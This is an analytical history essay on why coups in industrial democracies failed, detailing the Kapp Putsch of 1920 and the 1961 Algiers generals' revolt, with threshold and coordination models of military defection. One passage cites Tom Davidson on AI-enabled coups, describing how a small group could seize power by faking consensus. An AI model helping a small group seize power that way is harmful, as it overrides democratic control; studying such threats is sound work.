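# Why coup attempts in advanced democracies failed: Berlin 1920, Algiers 1961, Italy 1964 and 1970, Spain 1981

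## What a coup needs from other people

A coup, or "putsch" in German, is a sudden, illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to take over the national government by force or the threat of it. Coups are most common in poorer countries with weak institutions, but a few have happened in industrial democracies. Paramilitary troops occupied Berlin in March 1920, a group of generals seized Algiers in April 1961 to bring down the government in Paris, and armed Civil Guards stormed the Spanish parliament in February 1981. All three attempts collapsed within a week. In Italy, plotters drew up plans in 1964 and 1970 but carried neither through.

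A common explanation for why these coup attempts failed is that too many people declined to help, including strikers, clerks, conscripts, fellow officers and a king. Judging that explanation requires knowing what plotters need from people outside the plot, and when.

### Coups, self-coups and soft coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by Powell and Thyne, defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive, whether or not anyone dies. This excludes a police mutiny over food rations, which does not threaten the head of government, and a popular uprising, which comes from outside the state. An attempt succeeds if its leaders hold power for at least seven days, a cut-off that Powell and Thyne call "somewhat arbitrary". They also exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments have reasons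 to invent them, so the Italian plans of 1964 and 1970 would hardly count as coup attempts.

In a self-coup, a leader already in office uses force or emergency powers to remove the limits on that office. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022. The research institute GIGA (2025) also classifies the South Korean president's declaration of martial law in December 2024 as a self-coup. A leader who tries this already has things that other plotters must capture, such as the chain of command and a claim on the airwaves. This may partly explain why around 80% of self-coups succeed, a figure from an Asia Times analysis of the Korean case.

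In a soft coup, the plotters use the threat of the army to make politicians install a new government by apparently legal steps, such as a resignation followed by a vote in parliament. Soft coups can be hard to distinguish from legal political pressure, which is how Powell and Thyne classed a Thai general's public advice to the prime minister to step down in 2008. A soft coup's success depends largely on whether the politicians believe that troops will move in if they refuse.

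### Seizure and consolidation

Coups have two stages. In the seizure, the plotters take the ministries, the parliament, the telephone exchange and the head of government. In the consolidation, they get the rest of the state and society to obey. *The Anti-Coup*, a handbook on civil resistance by Sharp and Jenkins, bases its argument on the difference between the two. Plotters who occupy a railway yard, for example, do not control the railway if its workers will not run the trains. Sharp and Jenkins wrote to promote nonviolent defence, which is a reason to check their reading of particular cases, but the distinction holds whether or not one shares their aim.

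| Who | Stage | What the plotters need from them | What refusal looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Troops in the plot | Seizure | Leave barracks, occupy buildings, make arrests | Staying put or turning back |
| Other army units | Seizure | Stay out of the way | Blocking roads, arresting the plotters |
| Officials, judges and police | Consolidation | Pay out money, issue orders and enforce them | Losing files, declining posts, not coming to work |
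| Technicians, printers and broadcasters | Both | Keep power, telephones and transmitters running for the new rulers | Shutting down, or carrying the government's messages |
| The public | Consolidation | Go to work and accept the new government | Strikes and demonstrations |

Sharp and Jenkins add religious leaders, former officials and royalty, whose endorsement helps persuade everyone else that the new rulers have a right to govern.

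The table does not show that passivity can either help or hurt the plotters. On the first day it mostly helps them, because they can take a capital with a few thousand men as long as everyone else stays in barracks and waits. Once they hold the ministries, it starts to hurt them, because they need the clerks who are staying at home. A regiment that stays in barracks helps plotters who only wanted it out of the way, but its inaction may defeat plotters who were counting on it to march.

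Human refusal is when someone whose help the plotters need withholds it, whether by disobeying openly, delaying or staying away. Mass noncooperation is refusal by large numbers of ordinary people, such as strikers, clerks and conscripts. Elite defection is refusal by the few people whose choices influence many others, such as generals, ministers, senior officials or a king. It includes refusal by expected allies who never join the coup.

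### Ten regiments

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers side with whoever they expect other soldiers to side with, which makes a coup a contest over expectations. An officer may therefore dislike a plot and still go along with it, or favour it and stay in barracks. Singh draws on a worldwide count of coups and on interviews in Ghana. He treats coups as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Most of the Ghanaian officers said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, according to Orbach's 2017 review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. They did not want to be on the losing side or, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds, to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost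 cause.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models the choice of whether to join a coup as a bet. Joining a coup that succeeds brings a benefit *b*, joining one that fails brings a loss *k*, and staying out brings neither. If *P* is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when *P* × *b* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *k*, or when *P* is greater than *k* / (*b* + *k*). If prison would be three times as bad for an officer as promotion would be good, joining is worthwhile only if the officer thinks success is more than 75% likely. The chance of success rises with the number who join, so each officer has to guess what the others will do.

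*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) presents a cruder version without probabilities. Each member of a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot.

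Now take an army of ten regiments, each of which joins a coup once a given number of others have joined. Suppose that the thresholds are these:

0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first two regiments are the plotters' own and move unprompted. Their move satisfies the regiment that was waiting for two, which makes three, which satisfies the next, and so on until all ten have joined. Change the single 2 to a 3:

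0, 0, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Nine of the ten commanders are just as willing to join as they were in the first case, but the coup stops after two regiments move because nobody is willing to be third. Someone who saw only the results would conclude that the army was disloyal in the first case and loyal in the second. Granovetter's main warning is against that inference. A coup's failure is therefore weak evidence that most of the army opposed it.

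A broadcast changes how many regiments commanders believe have joined. Suppose that in the stalled coup the plotters take the radio station and persuade everyone that three regiments are with them, when they have two. Both regiments with a threshold of 3 now join, which makes four, and the rest follow, so the false report becomes true. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh calls such beliefs "self-fulfilling expectations" and says that the broadcast should announce a coup that has already succeeded. A meeting can serve the same purpose. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who studies how a small group might use AI to seize power, describes a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters gather the senior commanders and announce that everyone present has agreed, and nobody objects. Davidson thinks that a tenth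 of an army could win this way against a majority that would rather keep the old government, as long as the majority never learns that it is the majority.

The government can also influence what commanders believe other units are doing. If a president or king persuades the commanders in the first army that one of the two rebel regiments has gone back to barracks, the regiment that was waiting for two others to rebel stays where it is.

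A visible strike raises the thresholds. Every commander sees that the plotters may take the capital and still be unable to run the country, so each wants more regiments to have joined before taking the risk. If the strike adds one to each of the eight hesitant thresholds in the first army, they run from 3 to 10, and the coup stops at two regiments. Even a late strike can work if regiments are free to change their minds. Once all ten have joined, each commander sees nine others. The one who now wants ten pulls out. That leaves only eight others for the one who wants nine, who also pulls out, and the withdrawals continue until only the original two remain.

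The model simplifies Singh's argument. It gives every regiment the same weight, whereas Singh finds that coups led by senior generals are much more likely to succeed than those led by junior officers. In the model, it would also be enough to deceive one commander privately. In Singh's account, officers also need to know what the others have heard, so an announcement to the whole country is more effective than a rumour. Singh would probably resist adding the strike to the model, since *Seizing Power* gives civilians little influence unless they can sway officers.

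Real armies are not so finely balanced either. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran Granovetter's model but let people sometimes act a little before or after reaching their threshold, and most of the extreme sensitivity disappeared. In the ten-regiment example, one colonel who acts early can fill the gap at three. Sensitivity falls more in large groups than in small ones, so ten regiments would keep some of the fragility. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory tests have given only limited support to the more formal models. The example is best used to illustrate why small events might matter, while deciding whether they did in Berlin or Madrid requires evidence from each place.

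How much a broadcast can achieve also depends on the technology of the time. Germany had no public radio in 1920, but France had a state broadcaster in 1961 and Spain had one in 1981. In a later preface to *Coup d'État*, the classic manual on the subject, Edward Luttwak wrote that plotters can no longer expect to gain much by seizing "the radio station".

### How advanced the democracies were

Germany, France, Italy and Spain were advanced in that they had industrial economies, professional civil services, trade unions and elected parliaments, but most of their constitutional systems were very young. The Weimar Republic was sixteen months old when the troops marched into Berlin in 1920. France's Fifth Republic was two and a half years old in April 1961, and Spain's constitution had been in force for two years in 1981. Italy's republic, founded in 1946, was the oldest, at eighteen years when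 the first plot there took place in 1964.

Coups are more common in young regimes. In the data that Baker and colleagues use, the average time since a country's last change of regime was 17 years in years without a coup, 11 for failed coups and under 6 for successful ones. Once they allow for income, growth and other differences, older regimes still face fewer attempts, but age no longer has a clear effect on whether an attempt succeeds. Davidson describes mature democracies as "pretty robust" to military coups, but none of the four democracies had existed long enough to be mature.

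The Fifth Republic had itself begun under the threat of an army revolt. In May 1958 France had been fighting Algerian nationalists for more than three years, and most of its army was in Algeria, where, according to *Political leadership in France*, the authority of the state was weak. When Paris seemed ready to negotiate, rioters in Algiers occupied a government building. The putschists then formed a Committee of Public Safety and demanded a new government under General Charles de Gaulle, the wartime leader, who had left office in 1946. On 24 May troops from Algeria took Corsica with little bloodshed, and We Are The Mighty recounts that their commanders believed paratroopers could take an airfield a few miles from Paris. They never had to try, because at the end of the month President René Coty asked de Gaulle to form a government, according to Deseret News' *This week in history de Gaulle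 returns to power*. De Gaulle accepted on condition that the system changed, and Chemins de mémoire's *1958 A new Republic at war* dates the constitutional reform to October. The journal Historical Materialism describes the rebels' basic demand as met "under the barest conditions of formal legality". This was close to a soft coup, backed by a real seizure in Algiers and Corsica, and it worked because the politicians in Paris gave way before anyone found out how many soldiers on the mainland would have fought.

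### The limits of comparing failures

The three failed coups and two abandoned plans are a small sample, and they were chosen because they failed. They therefore can't show whether strikes and hesitant garrisons were just as common in coups that succeeded. Sharp and Jenkins concede that similar resistance has failed elsewhere. May 1958 allows some comparison, because the threat of a coup succeeded then in a country much like the others, but it is a single case.

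Coups that were never attempted are harder to study. An officer who expects the army to split and the unions to strike may drop the idea, and probably leaves no record of it. Lists of known plots do not fill this gap. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* records 281 conspiracies since 1945, but such counts depend heavily on what governments choose to disclose, and the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2015) warns that authorities often use alleged plots to justify repressing their opponents.

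Deterrence also biases the record of coups that were attempted. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues from a theoretical model that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk. The success rate of coups, which is about one-half, would then reflect how much risk plotters will accept and reveal little about the governments they attack. If that is right, many plotters who foresaw refusals never made an attempt, and the refusals in Berlin, Algiers and Madrid were largely ones that plotters failed to foresee. A study of failed attempts would therefore understate how much the prospect of refusal protects a democracy.

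One can still check the order of events within each case. If a strike spread only after the plotters had given up, it did not stop them, and if a general had decided to stay in barracks before the king went on television, the speech did not win him over.

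## Berlin, March 1920: the Kapp Putsch and the general strike

On the morning of Saturday 13 March 1920, about 5,000 paramilitary troops marched into Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the army in and around the capital, had sent the troops. Kapp gave up four days later.

The general strike that people usually remember as defeating the Kapp Putsch took hold across the country only on Monday 15 March, when officials in the Berlin ministries had already been refusing to work for Kapp for two days. Up to 12 million people took part.

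### An order to disband

The Treaty of Versailles, in force since January 1920, required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men and to dissolve the Freikorps, volunteer units that the government had used against left-wing risings the year before. Gustav Noske, the Social Democratic defence minister, ordered the dissolution of the naval brigade led by Hermann Ehrhardt. Its men wore swastikas on their helmets and refused to fly the republic's flag, according to *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch* (German History in Documents and Images). That account and Friedmann's *März 1920* date Noske's order to 29 February, while Schneider's *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (2021) puts it a month earlier. At a parade of the brigade on 1 March, Lüttwitz declared that he would not accept its loss.

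Officers around Lüttwitz had been thinking about a coup since the previous summer. *Märzrevolution 1920* (Lucas 1970) describes how Captain Waldemar Pabst set troops marching on Berlin in July 1919 to make Lüttwitz dictator. Lüttwitz helped stop him, and later explained that he had not thought enough about such an undertaking and that nobody had prepared for it. Pabst had a decree ready that threatened death for producing or distributing calls to strike, so at least some of the plotters expected a strike eight months before they faced one.

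A few days after Pabst's attempt, Lüttwitz asked his commanders and staff officers what the army should do if the government rejected its demands. Half favoured coercion and the rest would go no further than pressure, so Lüttwitz had good reason to know that the army might split.

On the evening of 10 March 1920 Lüttwitz took his demands to Noske and the president, Friedrich Ebert. He wanted new elections, a cabinet of experts, the dismissal of the army's chief, General Walther Reinhardt, the supreme command for himself and the withdrawal of the order against the brigade. Ebert and Noske refused and told him to resign. According to Mährle's centenary article, *Reichswehr gegen Reichswehr*, they relieved him of his command that day and provisionally retired him the next, but Schneider criticises them for not dismissing him when he refused to resign. Either way, Ehrhardt kept taking orders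 from Lüttwitz.

Lüttwitz asked Ehrhardt on 11 March whether he could occupy Berlin that evening, but Ehrhardt wanted another day. Lüttwitz only then told Kapp's circle of nationalist politicians and former officers to have a government ready by the morning of 13 March. They were unprepared but agreed, partly because friends in the police had warned them that warrants were out for their arrest.

### The night of 12 to 13 March

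Ehrhardt's men left their camp outside Berlin at about ten in the evening. Two generals went to meet them and came back with an ultimatum that expired at seven the next morning. At about one in the morning, Noske called the senior commanders together and asked them to defend the government quarter.

Reinhardt wanted to fight, and Mährle describes him as the only commander who did. So does *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht 1966), the memoir of an official who reached the Chancellery later that night. In other accounts, a second officer also wanted to fight. According to Mährle, the rest refused mainly because they had hardly any reliable troops near Berlin and expected to lose, and because they feared that a battle would split the army and undo the work of rebuilding it.

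General Hans von Seeckt, who headed what had been the general staff, is often quoted as telling Noske that "Reichswehr does not fire on Reichswehr" (the Reichswehr was the German army), but Mährle says he argued along those lines without using those words. Schneider lists Seeckt among the plotters' spokesmen. The police were no help to Noske either, because they had joined the coup, according to Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch*.

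The commanders' refusal was an elite defection from the government rather than from the putsch. Noske still wanted to wait with one company and some machine guns in the Tiergarten, the park beside the government quarter, and open fire when the rebels advanced. Brecht recalls that Noske was convinced this would end the putsch. Mährle thinks armed resistance was barely feasible that night. The cabinet instead chose to leave for Dresden to avoid capture by the rebels.

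Vice-Chancellor Eugen Schiffer and two Social Democrats stayed behind as the government's representatives, according to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a left-wing foundation. The ministers who left found little safety in Dresden. General Maercker, the regional commander, would not work with Kapp, but he would not back Ebert unconditionally, and offered to mediate. The ministers moved on to Stuttgart by an ordinary night train. On the way they telegraphed for a military unit to receive them, if possible with music, then cancelled the request because someone wondered whether the soldiers would arrest them. The Stuttgart garrison proved loyal. Brecht remembers that one of the cabinet's main tasks there was to find out which units in Germany were on its side.

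### Who issued the strike call

As the ministers left the Chancellery, the government's press chief, Ulrich Rauscher, handed Brecht a call for a general strike and asked him to pass it to the newspapers. Rauscher had written the names of the Social Democratic members of the government at the bottom. Brecht passed it on, and if he remembered correctly, the call went out before Ehrhardt's men reached the government quarter.

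Sharp and Jenkins say that the strike call went out under the names of Ebert and the Social Democratic ministers without their official approval. Mährle attributes it to Ebert, those ministers and their parliamentary party, and does not mention any lack of approval. Brecht's account fits either version, because he saw who wrote the names but does not report who had agreed to their use. But his account conflicts with Sharp and Jenkins's order of events, in which the call came after a strike had broken out in Berlin.

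Ebert and his ministers also issued a proclamation from Dresden on 13 March. They told Germans to obey only the constitutional government, which alone could issue orders and payments, and told soldiers to defend the constitution. The proclamation did not mention a strike, possibly because it was also signed by liberal and Catholic ministers, whose names were not on the strike call.

The fleeing government's written call could hardly have produced a strike of this size without the unions. According to Schneider's chronology, the main trade union federation under Carl Legien and its white-collar partner backed the call on the afternoon of 13 March. The Communists, who detested the government and at first refused to help rescue it, backed the strike on 14 March. The Christian unions followed on 15 March and the civil servants' federation on 16 March. Many of their members had stopped work before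 their leaders asked them to.

### Saturday morning in the ministries

At seven o'clock Kapp and two other men walked into the Chancellery and asked State Secretary Albert, its senior official, whether he was the former state secretary. Albert replied that he was the present one and advised them to take off their hats. He then turned his back on Kapp and left through the garden.

A little later a man with two soldiers carrying hand grenades asked Brecht to work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht said that he knew only Chancellor Bauer. The man objected that Brecht had also sworn an oath to the Kaiser and had then worked for Ebert anyway. Brecht answered that in 1918 the last imperial chancellor had told officials to work for Ebert, but Ebert and Bauer had not told them to work for Kapp.

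Brecht then left the building with the Chancellery's metal stamps in his coat pocket. He remembered how bare the revolutionary government's first decrees had looked in 1918 without an official stamp, and he did not want Kapp to have one.

The officials had some warning, since Brecht writes in the German text of the memoir that each minister had agreed that night to inform his own state secretary. The officials' refusal was therefore partly the government's doing, and it began before the strike. Rosenberg (1936) agrees on the timing in *A History of the German Republic*, saying that passive resistance in the Berlin ministries paralysed Kapp's central government from the beginning.

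The number of officials who refused is less certain. Brecht was describing his own colleagues, and some historians think most senior officials sympathised with the coup and were waiting to see who won. Schneider says officials broke with the elected government in significant numbers only in the east. Prussia later removed 88 county administrators and six more senior officials for being ready to follow the plotters, so compliance was fairly common outside the capital.

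Kapp issued a proclamation dated 13 March, which Mährle reproduces. The journalist Georg Cleinow, in *Hetzpolitik — Aufbaupolitik*, also mentions drafts of proclamations among the disorder in the Chancellery's upper rooms on the afternoon of 17 March. The popular story that the new regime could not issue its manifesto because it could not find a typist may have some basis, but neither Brecht nor Schneider tells it, and Kapp still managed to put his case on paper. Brecht's stamps are a better example of how one official could obstruct the new government, although that account too rests on one man's recollection.

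### The strike takes hold

On Sunday 14 March the strike was still mainly a Berlin affair, but on Monday it spread to the whole country. Schneider puts the number of strikers at 12 million. Trains, trams and buses stopped running, and nobody delivered letters, connected telephone calls or printed newspapers. In Berlin the electricity, gas and water failed. Brecht's brother had expected to lose the water. When Brecht telephoned him at half past six on Saturday morning to ask what he would do in the last half hour before a putsch, he said he would fill the bathtub.

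The strike made it impossible to run the country and cut the plotters off from the rest of the army, since military units in Berlin could communicate only by courier. This left Kapp few ways to create the expectation of success that Singh considers decisive. The newspaper offices that Ehrhardt's men had occupied were of little use without printers. A commander in the west could see that the trains had stopped but could not easily learn what was happening in Berlin. This explanation is an inference from Singh's theory, and the historians of the putsch do not put it this way.

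Kapp's behaviour is better evidence that the strike hurt him. He met Legien and offered the unions a share in his government if they called off the strike, but Legien refused. Kapp then ordered that strike leaders and pickets be summarily executed, and Freikorps soldiers in several towns fired on strikers and demonstrators. Neither the offer nor the threat got people back to work.

Some employers also backed the strikers. *Big Business and the Kapp Putsch* (Feldman 1971) cites a resolution in which chemical employers called the strike justified and declared unconditional solidarity with the workers. The Ruhr mining industry was more careful. A resolution by its joint body of employers and unions referred to the "Kapp government" on 15 March and to "Herr Kapp" on 16 March. The national employers' association printed the text in April with the false date of 14 March, which Feldman believes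 was deliberate. After the coup failed, people had reason to claim they had opposed it early, so any refusal known only from later accounts calls for caution.

### Money, posts and police

The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to give the plotters money. Schneider specifies that it would not pay the rebel soldiers' wages. Sharp and Jenkins also report the refusal, as does German History in Documents and Images, but none of the three sources gives the day, so it is unclear whether the bank refused before the strike had taken hold or only once Kapp was visibly in trouble.

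The refusals of ministerial posts are just as hard to date. Several well-known conservatives and former state secretaries declined to serve, and Sharp and Jenkins say that qualified people refused to join the cabinet. Kapp and Lüttwitz had promised a government of experts, so they needed such men both to run the ministries and to make the regime look respectable. They might have expected these men to be allies, and the refusals were probably a more damaging elite defection than the loss of a few declared opponents.

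The Security Police, a heavily armed force that lived in barracks, changed sides late. Its Berlin units accepted the new rulers on 13 March but, Sharp and Jenkins report, demanded Kapp's resignation on 17 March.

| When | Who refused | What they refused | Before the strike took hold on 15 March? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 March, about 1 a.m. | All but one or two senior commanders | To defend the elected government | Yes |
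| 13 March, from 7 a.m. | Officials in the Berlin ministries | To work for Kapp | Yes |
| 13 March, afternoon | Leaders of the main union federations | To accept the new government | Yes |
| No exact date | Conservatives and former state secretaries | To become ministers | Unknown |
| No exact date | The Reichsbank | To pay the rebel troops | Unknown |
| 15 March onwards | Up to 12 million strikers | To work | The strike itself |
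| 17 March | Berlin Security Police | To go on accepting Kapp | No |
| 17 to 18 March | Lüttwitz's own commanders | To keep him on as dictator | No |

### What brought Kapp down

Feldman describes the plotters as too narrow and too divided a group to succeed. Kapp wanted far-reaching changes to the constitution. Lüttwitz wanted a cabinet of experts, new elections and a larger army. A frightened government could have granted most of Lüttwitz's demands and survived. Feldman nevertheless attributes the regime's end to the officials' refusal to cooperate and the strike. He calls Johannes Erger's 1967 book the most important study of the putsch, but criticises it for underestimating the strike's political and psychological effect and for looking only at Berlin. Brecht gives equal weight to the shallowness of the putsch, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most state secretaries.

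The order of events slightly supports the view that the strike forced Kapp to bargain. The officials refused first, but their refusal alone did not make him give up over the weekend. On Saturday he felt strong enough to put Vice-Chancellor Schiffer in custody. He released Schiffer on Sunday, and the two sides began to negotiate on Monday, the day the strike became national. Two days of empty ministries may also have contributed.

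By Tuesday evening Kapp was trying to reach Schiffer through a group of Berlin industrialists, playing on their fear of a left-wing rising. One of them, Walther Rathenau, failed to bring the two together. Feldman attributes this to a breakdown of the telephones and a false report that Kapp had already resigned. The coup did not end until the next day.

Kapp resigned on Wednesday 17 March. Rosenberg writes in *The Kapp Putsch and the Working Class* that bad news from most of the country had driven Kapp to despair. Lüttwitz tried to carry on as a military dictator, but his commanders deserted him within a day. The end of the putsch was also partly negotiated. Schiffer and the leaders of the centre-right parties had offered early elections, a new cabinet and an amnesty in return for both men's resignations, even though the ministers in Stuttgart all opposed negotiating with Kapp.

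The army's part is the hardest to judge. The commands in Berlin and the eastern provinces accepted Kapp. Most commanders elsewhere declared for neither side, and Rosenberg mentions regiments in which ordinary soldiers arrested officers who supported the putsch. German History in Documents and Images notes that some officers refused Kapp's orders but that the army did nothing to stop him. The commanders' waiting helped Kapp on Saturday, when he only needed the Berlin garrison to stand aside, but by Wednesday he needed the rest of the army to join him, and it had not. According to Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*, the far right concluded that further coups were futile as long as the army stayed neutral.

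The strike probably confirmed a hesitation the commanders already had, although in the ten-regiment model a strike could keep commanders neutral. Half of Lüttwitz's commanders had opposed coercion in July 1919, when no strike was in progress, and Maercker was already hedging on the first day.

Rosenberg thinks the outcome depended on who led the putsch. If the leading politicians of the two main right-wing parties had headed it, he argues, the army, police and civil service would have obeyed them, and the workers could not have put up significant resistance. This is a strong claim about something that never happened, but Rosenberg could point to a case that supported it.

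### Munich in the same days

In Munich, army officers did bring down a government that week, in a soft coup. General Arnold von Möhl, Georg Escherich and the conservative official Gustav von Kahr demanded that Bavaria's Social Democratic government install an emergency regime. Premier Johannes Hoffmann and his ministers refused and resigned. The officers had already secured the support of the middle-class parties in the state parliament, which then legally elected Kahr premier.

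Workers in Munich also went on strike, and the cover photograph of Schneider's study shows the crowd outside the city's main station on 15 March. The strike did not return Hoffmann to office. Kahr's government promised loyalty to the national constitution and kept its distance from Kapp, so it survived his fall.

The officials in Munich also faced a different choice from Brecht's. Brecht could tell Kapp's man that no lawful authority had asked him to serve the new chancellor, whereas the Bavarian officials had a premier whom parliament had elected. Brecht makes a similar point about 1932 and 1933, when the constitutional president himself appointed the new chancellors. He says most ministerial officials supported the president then, as they had in 1920, but this now meant serving the new government instead of resisting it.

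In the provinces east of the Elbe, many officials and garrisons went over to Kapp. Rosenberg says that Kapp had the upper hand there on the whole, although the strike caused him great difficulty. Both Munich and the east suggest that a strike could not quickly remove new rulers whom the officials and the army accepted, though a few days is a short test of any strike. The two cases do not show whether the officials or the army mattered more, because in both places they largely acted together.

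The Berlin coup most plausibly failed because officials refused to cooperate and workers then went on strike. The officials kept Kapp from turning his occupation of the ministries into a working government, and the strike made it impossible for him to wait until they gave in. The plotters' haste made both problems worse, because two days of preparation had left them without allies who might have supplied other officials or persuaded the existing ones. Schneider's claim that the unions saved democracy with their strike gives too little credit to what had happened before Monday.

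### The cost

On 18 March Ehrhardt's brigade marched out of Berlin singing. When a crowd at the Brandenburg Gate booed, the soldiers fired into it with machine guns, killing 12 people and severely wounding 30. Fighting in the northern state of Mecklenburg-Schwerin killed 91 people. Sharp and Jenkins estimate that the plotters' forces killed several hundred people in all, but their account ends with the brigade's departure, and the worst violence came afterwards.

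The unions continued the strike after Kapp fell. They wanted to remove the conditions that had made the putsch possible, and demanded a purge of reactionary officials, the nationalisation of key industries and a decisive say in forming the next government. For a few days they discussed a workers' government under Legien. According to Rosenberg, the plan failed mainly because the left wing of the Independent Social Democrats, a party to the left of Ebert's, refused to take part. Schneider adds that Legien did not want to be chancellor. Work resumed on 23 March in return for promises that the government largely failed to keep.

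In the Ruhr, the coal and steel district in the west, workers had taken up arms against troops who sided with Kapp. They met few police. Lucas found that 9,250 Security Police were planned for the area, but that only 668 were in Essen, 308 in Gelsenkirchen and 253 in Bochum at the time of the putsch. A workers' army of at least 50,000 took Dortmund on 17 March and Essen two days later, and by 22 March it controlled the district. Some of its members now wanted to replace the republic with a government of workers' councils.

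After negotiations failed, the government sent in the army and the Freikorps at the start of April. These forces included the Loewenfeld brigade, which had taken part in the putsch and which Noske had ordered dissolved along with Ehrhardt's. The troops killed more than 1,000 workers, many of them in summary executions, and lost about 600 men. Seeckt, who had argued against fighting Ehrhardt, was by then head of the army. France occupied Frankfurt from 6 April to 17 May in response to the operation.

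The putsch also brought forward the national election, to 6 June 1920. The Social Democrats lost almost half their votes, and the three parties that had founded the republic lost their majority and never regained it. A minority government without the Social Democrats took office. The new elections and Reinhardt's resignation met two of the demands that Lüttwitz had made on 10 March.

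## Algiers, April 1961: the generals, the conscripts and de Gaulle's broadcast

In the early hours of Saturday 22 April 1961, Foreign Legion paratroopers took Algiers for a group of generals who wanted to keep Algeria French. The generals gave up on Tuesday evening, 25 April. Louis Terrenoire, de Gaulle's information minister, called the outcome a "victory of transistors", because conscripts had heard the president on portable radios ordering them not to obey the rebels. Brazzoduro, in *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie*, finds the phrase excessive but thinks it is partly right. But de Gaulle did not speak until eight o'clock on Sunday evening. By then the generals had already lost much of the support they were counting on, because the navy and the army commanders in Oran and Kabylia had refused to join them.

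### What the generals wanted

General Maurice Challe commanded the French forces in Algeria until 1960, when his removal cut short his offensive against the National Liberation Front (FLN), the movement fighting for independence. De Gaulle, whom the army's revolt of May 1958 had helped return to power, was moving towards giving up Algeria. In a referendum in January 1961, 75% of voters in mainland France backed self-determination, and on 11 April he declared that decolonisation was in France's interest. According to Rynja's study of the rebel officers' motives, *Non, je ne regrette rien* (2017), this speech made up Challe's mind. The next day Challe met Generals Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller to settle the plan. The fourth general, Raoul Salan, was in Madrid, where he had fled after publicly attacking de Gaulle's policy.

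A group of colonels had been meeting at the staff college in Paris since January. They first offered the leadership to General Jacques Massu, who refused out of loyalty to de Gaulle. Salan was available, but much of the army distrusted him. Challe had the standing they needed. Before agreeing, he asked a former colleague what Algeria would do if he led an attempt, and was wrongly told that it would follow.

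Challe told the crew who flew him to Algeria that he wanted to end the war quickly and hand de Gaulle a pacified Algeria on a platter. He expected this to take a few months. Salan, by contrast, wanted to bring de Gaulle down, and France's Constitutional Council attributed that aim to all the rebels in an opinion of 23 April. Even if Challe's account was true, he could keep Algeria only if the government in Paris gave way or fell.

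Grau (2016), in *From Counter-Insurgents to Right Wing Terrorists*, objects to histories that reduce the rebels to desperate fascists. He traces the revolt to France's defeat in Indochina in 1954, after which officers developed a theory of "revolutionary war" that made control of the population the main objective. In Algeria they ran villages, organised public works and recruited Muslim soldiers. They often promised that the army would never leave, and independence would break that promise. Major Hélie de Saint Marc, who led the paratroopers into Algiers, told his judges that he had rebelled for the Muslims who had fought beside him.

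Grau calls the rebel officers' theory a form of self-denial, because it blamed world communism for a revolt that colonial rule had provoked, and he describes the army's conduct as brutal. He also portrays an officer corps so cut off from France that it mistook its own opinions for the nation's. This isolation may explain why the rebels misjudged the conscripts, most of whom wanted to finish their service and go home.

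### One regiment takes the city

France had roughly half a million soldiers in Algeria, but the generals took the capital with one regiment, the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment. Saint Marc commanded it only because its colonel was on leave. He agreed to join on the morning of 21 April, on condition that there would be no unnecessary violence. He had earlier travelled to Paris to warn the armed forces ministry that the army might revolt, but nobody had taken him seriously.

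The authorities in Algiers had a more precise warning. Around midday on 21 April, police intelligence predicted a coup for that night, according to a report by the Swiss consul general reprinted in Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland (2007). General Gambiez, the commander-in-chief, set up roadblocks, but the paratroopers drove around them. When he tried to stop the column himself, soldiers told him that he was out of the running now that Challe and Zeller had arrived. They locked him up with Jean Morin, the government's chief representative in Algeria, and a visiting minister.

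The paratroopers who surrounded Morin's palace forgot to cut the telephones. Morin rang Paris and then the other regions. Admiral Querville, who commanded the navy in Algeria, and General Simon, who commanded in Kabylia, assured him that night that they would stay loyal.

At seven in the morning the captured radio station announced that the army had taken control of Algeria and the Sahara. Singh recommends this kind of broadcast, but at least two senior commanders knew that the claim was false. People could also hear stations that the generals did not control. The Swiss consul learned from one in mainland France that the generals had taken Algiers.

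### The plan for Paris

The plan also called for three columns of troops to seize the Paris police headquarters, the interior ministry and the Élysée, the president's palace, but they never did. Soon after the rising in Algiers, police in Paris arrested General Faure, one of the plotters, and the interior minister, Roger Frey, had other suspects rounded up.

Some of the generals' supporters had counted heavily on action in Paris. Philippe Marçais, a member of parliament for the Algiers suburbs, had told the Spanish consul general that taking power in Algeria would be easy and that the mainland French would not react if a few determined men seized the head of state at the same time. An anarchist editorial from 1961, republished by La Presse Anarchiste (2013), argues that the Paris action would certainly have succeeded if the government had not known of the plan. Nobody can know that, but the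 editorial is right that the plotters depended on surprise. The government's foreknowledge and Frey's arrests stopped the Paris plan, and people's refusal to cooperate had little to do with it.

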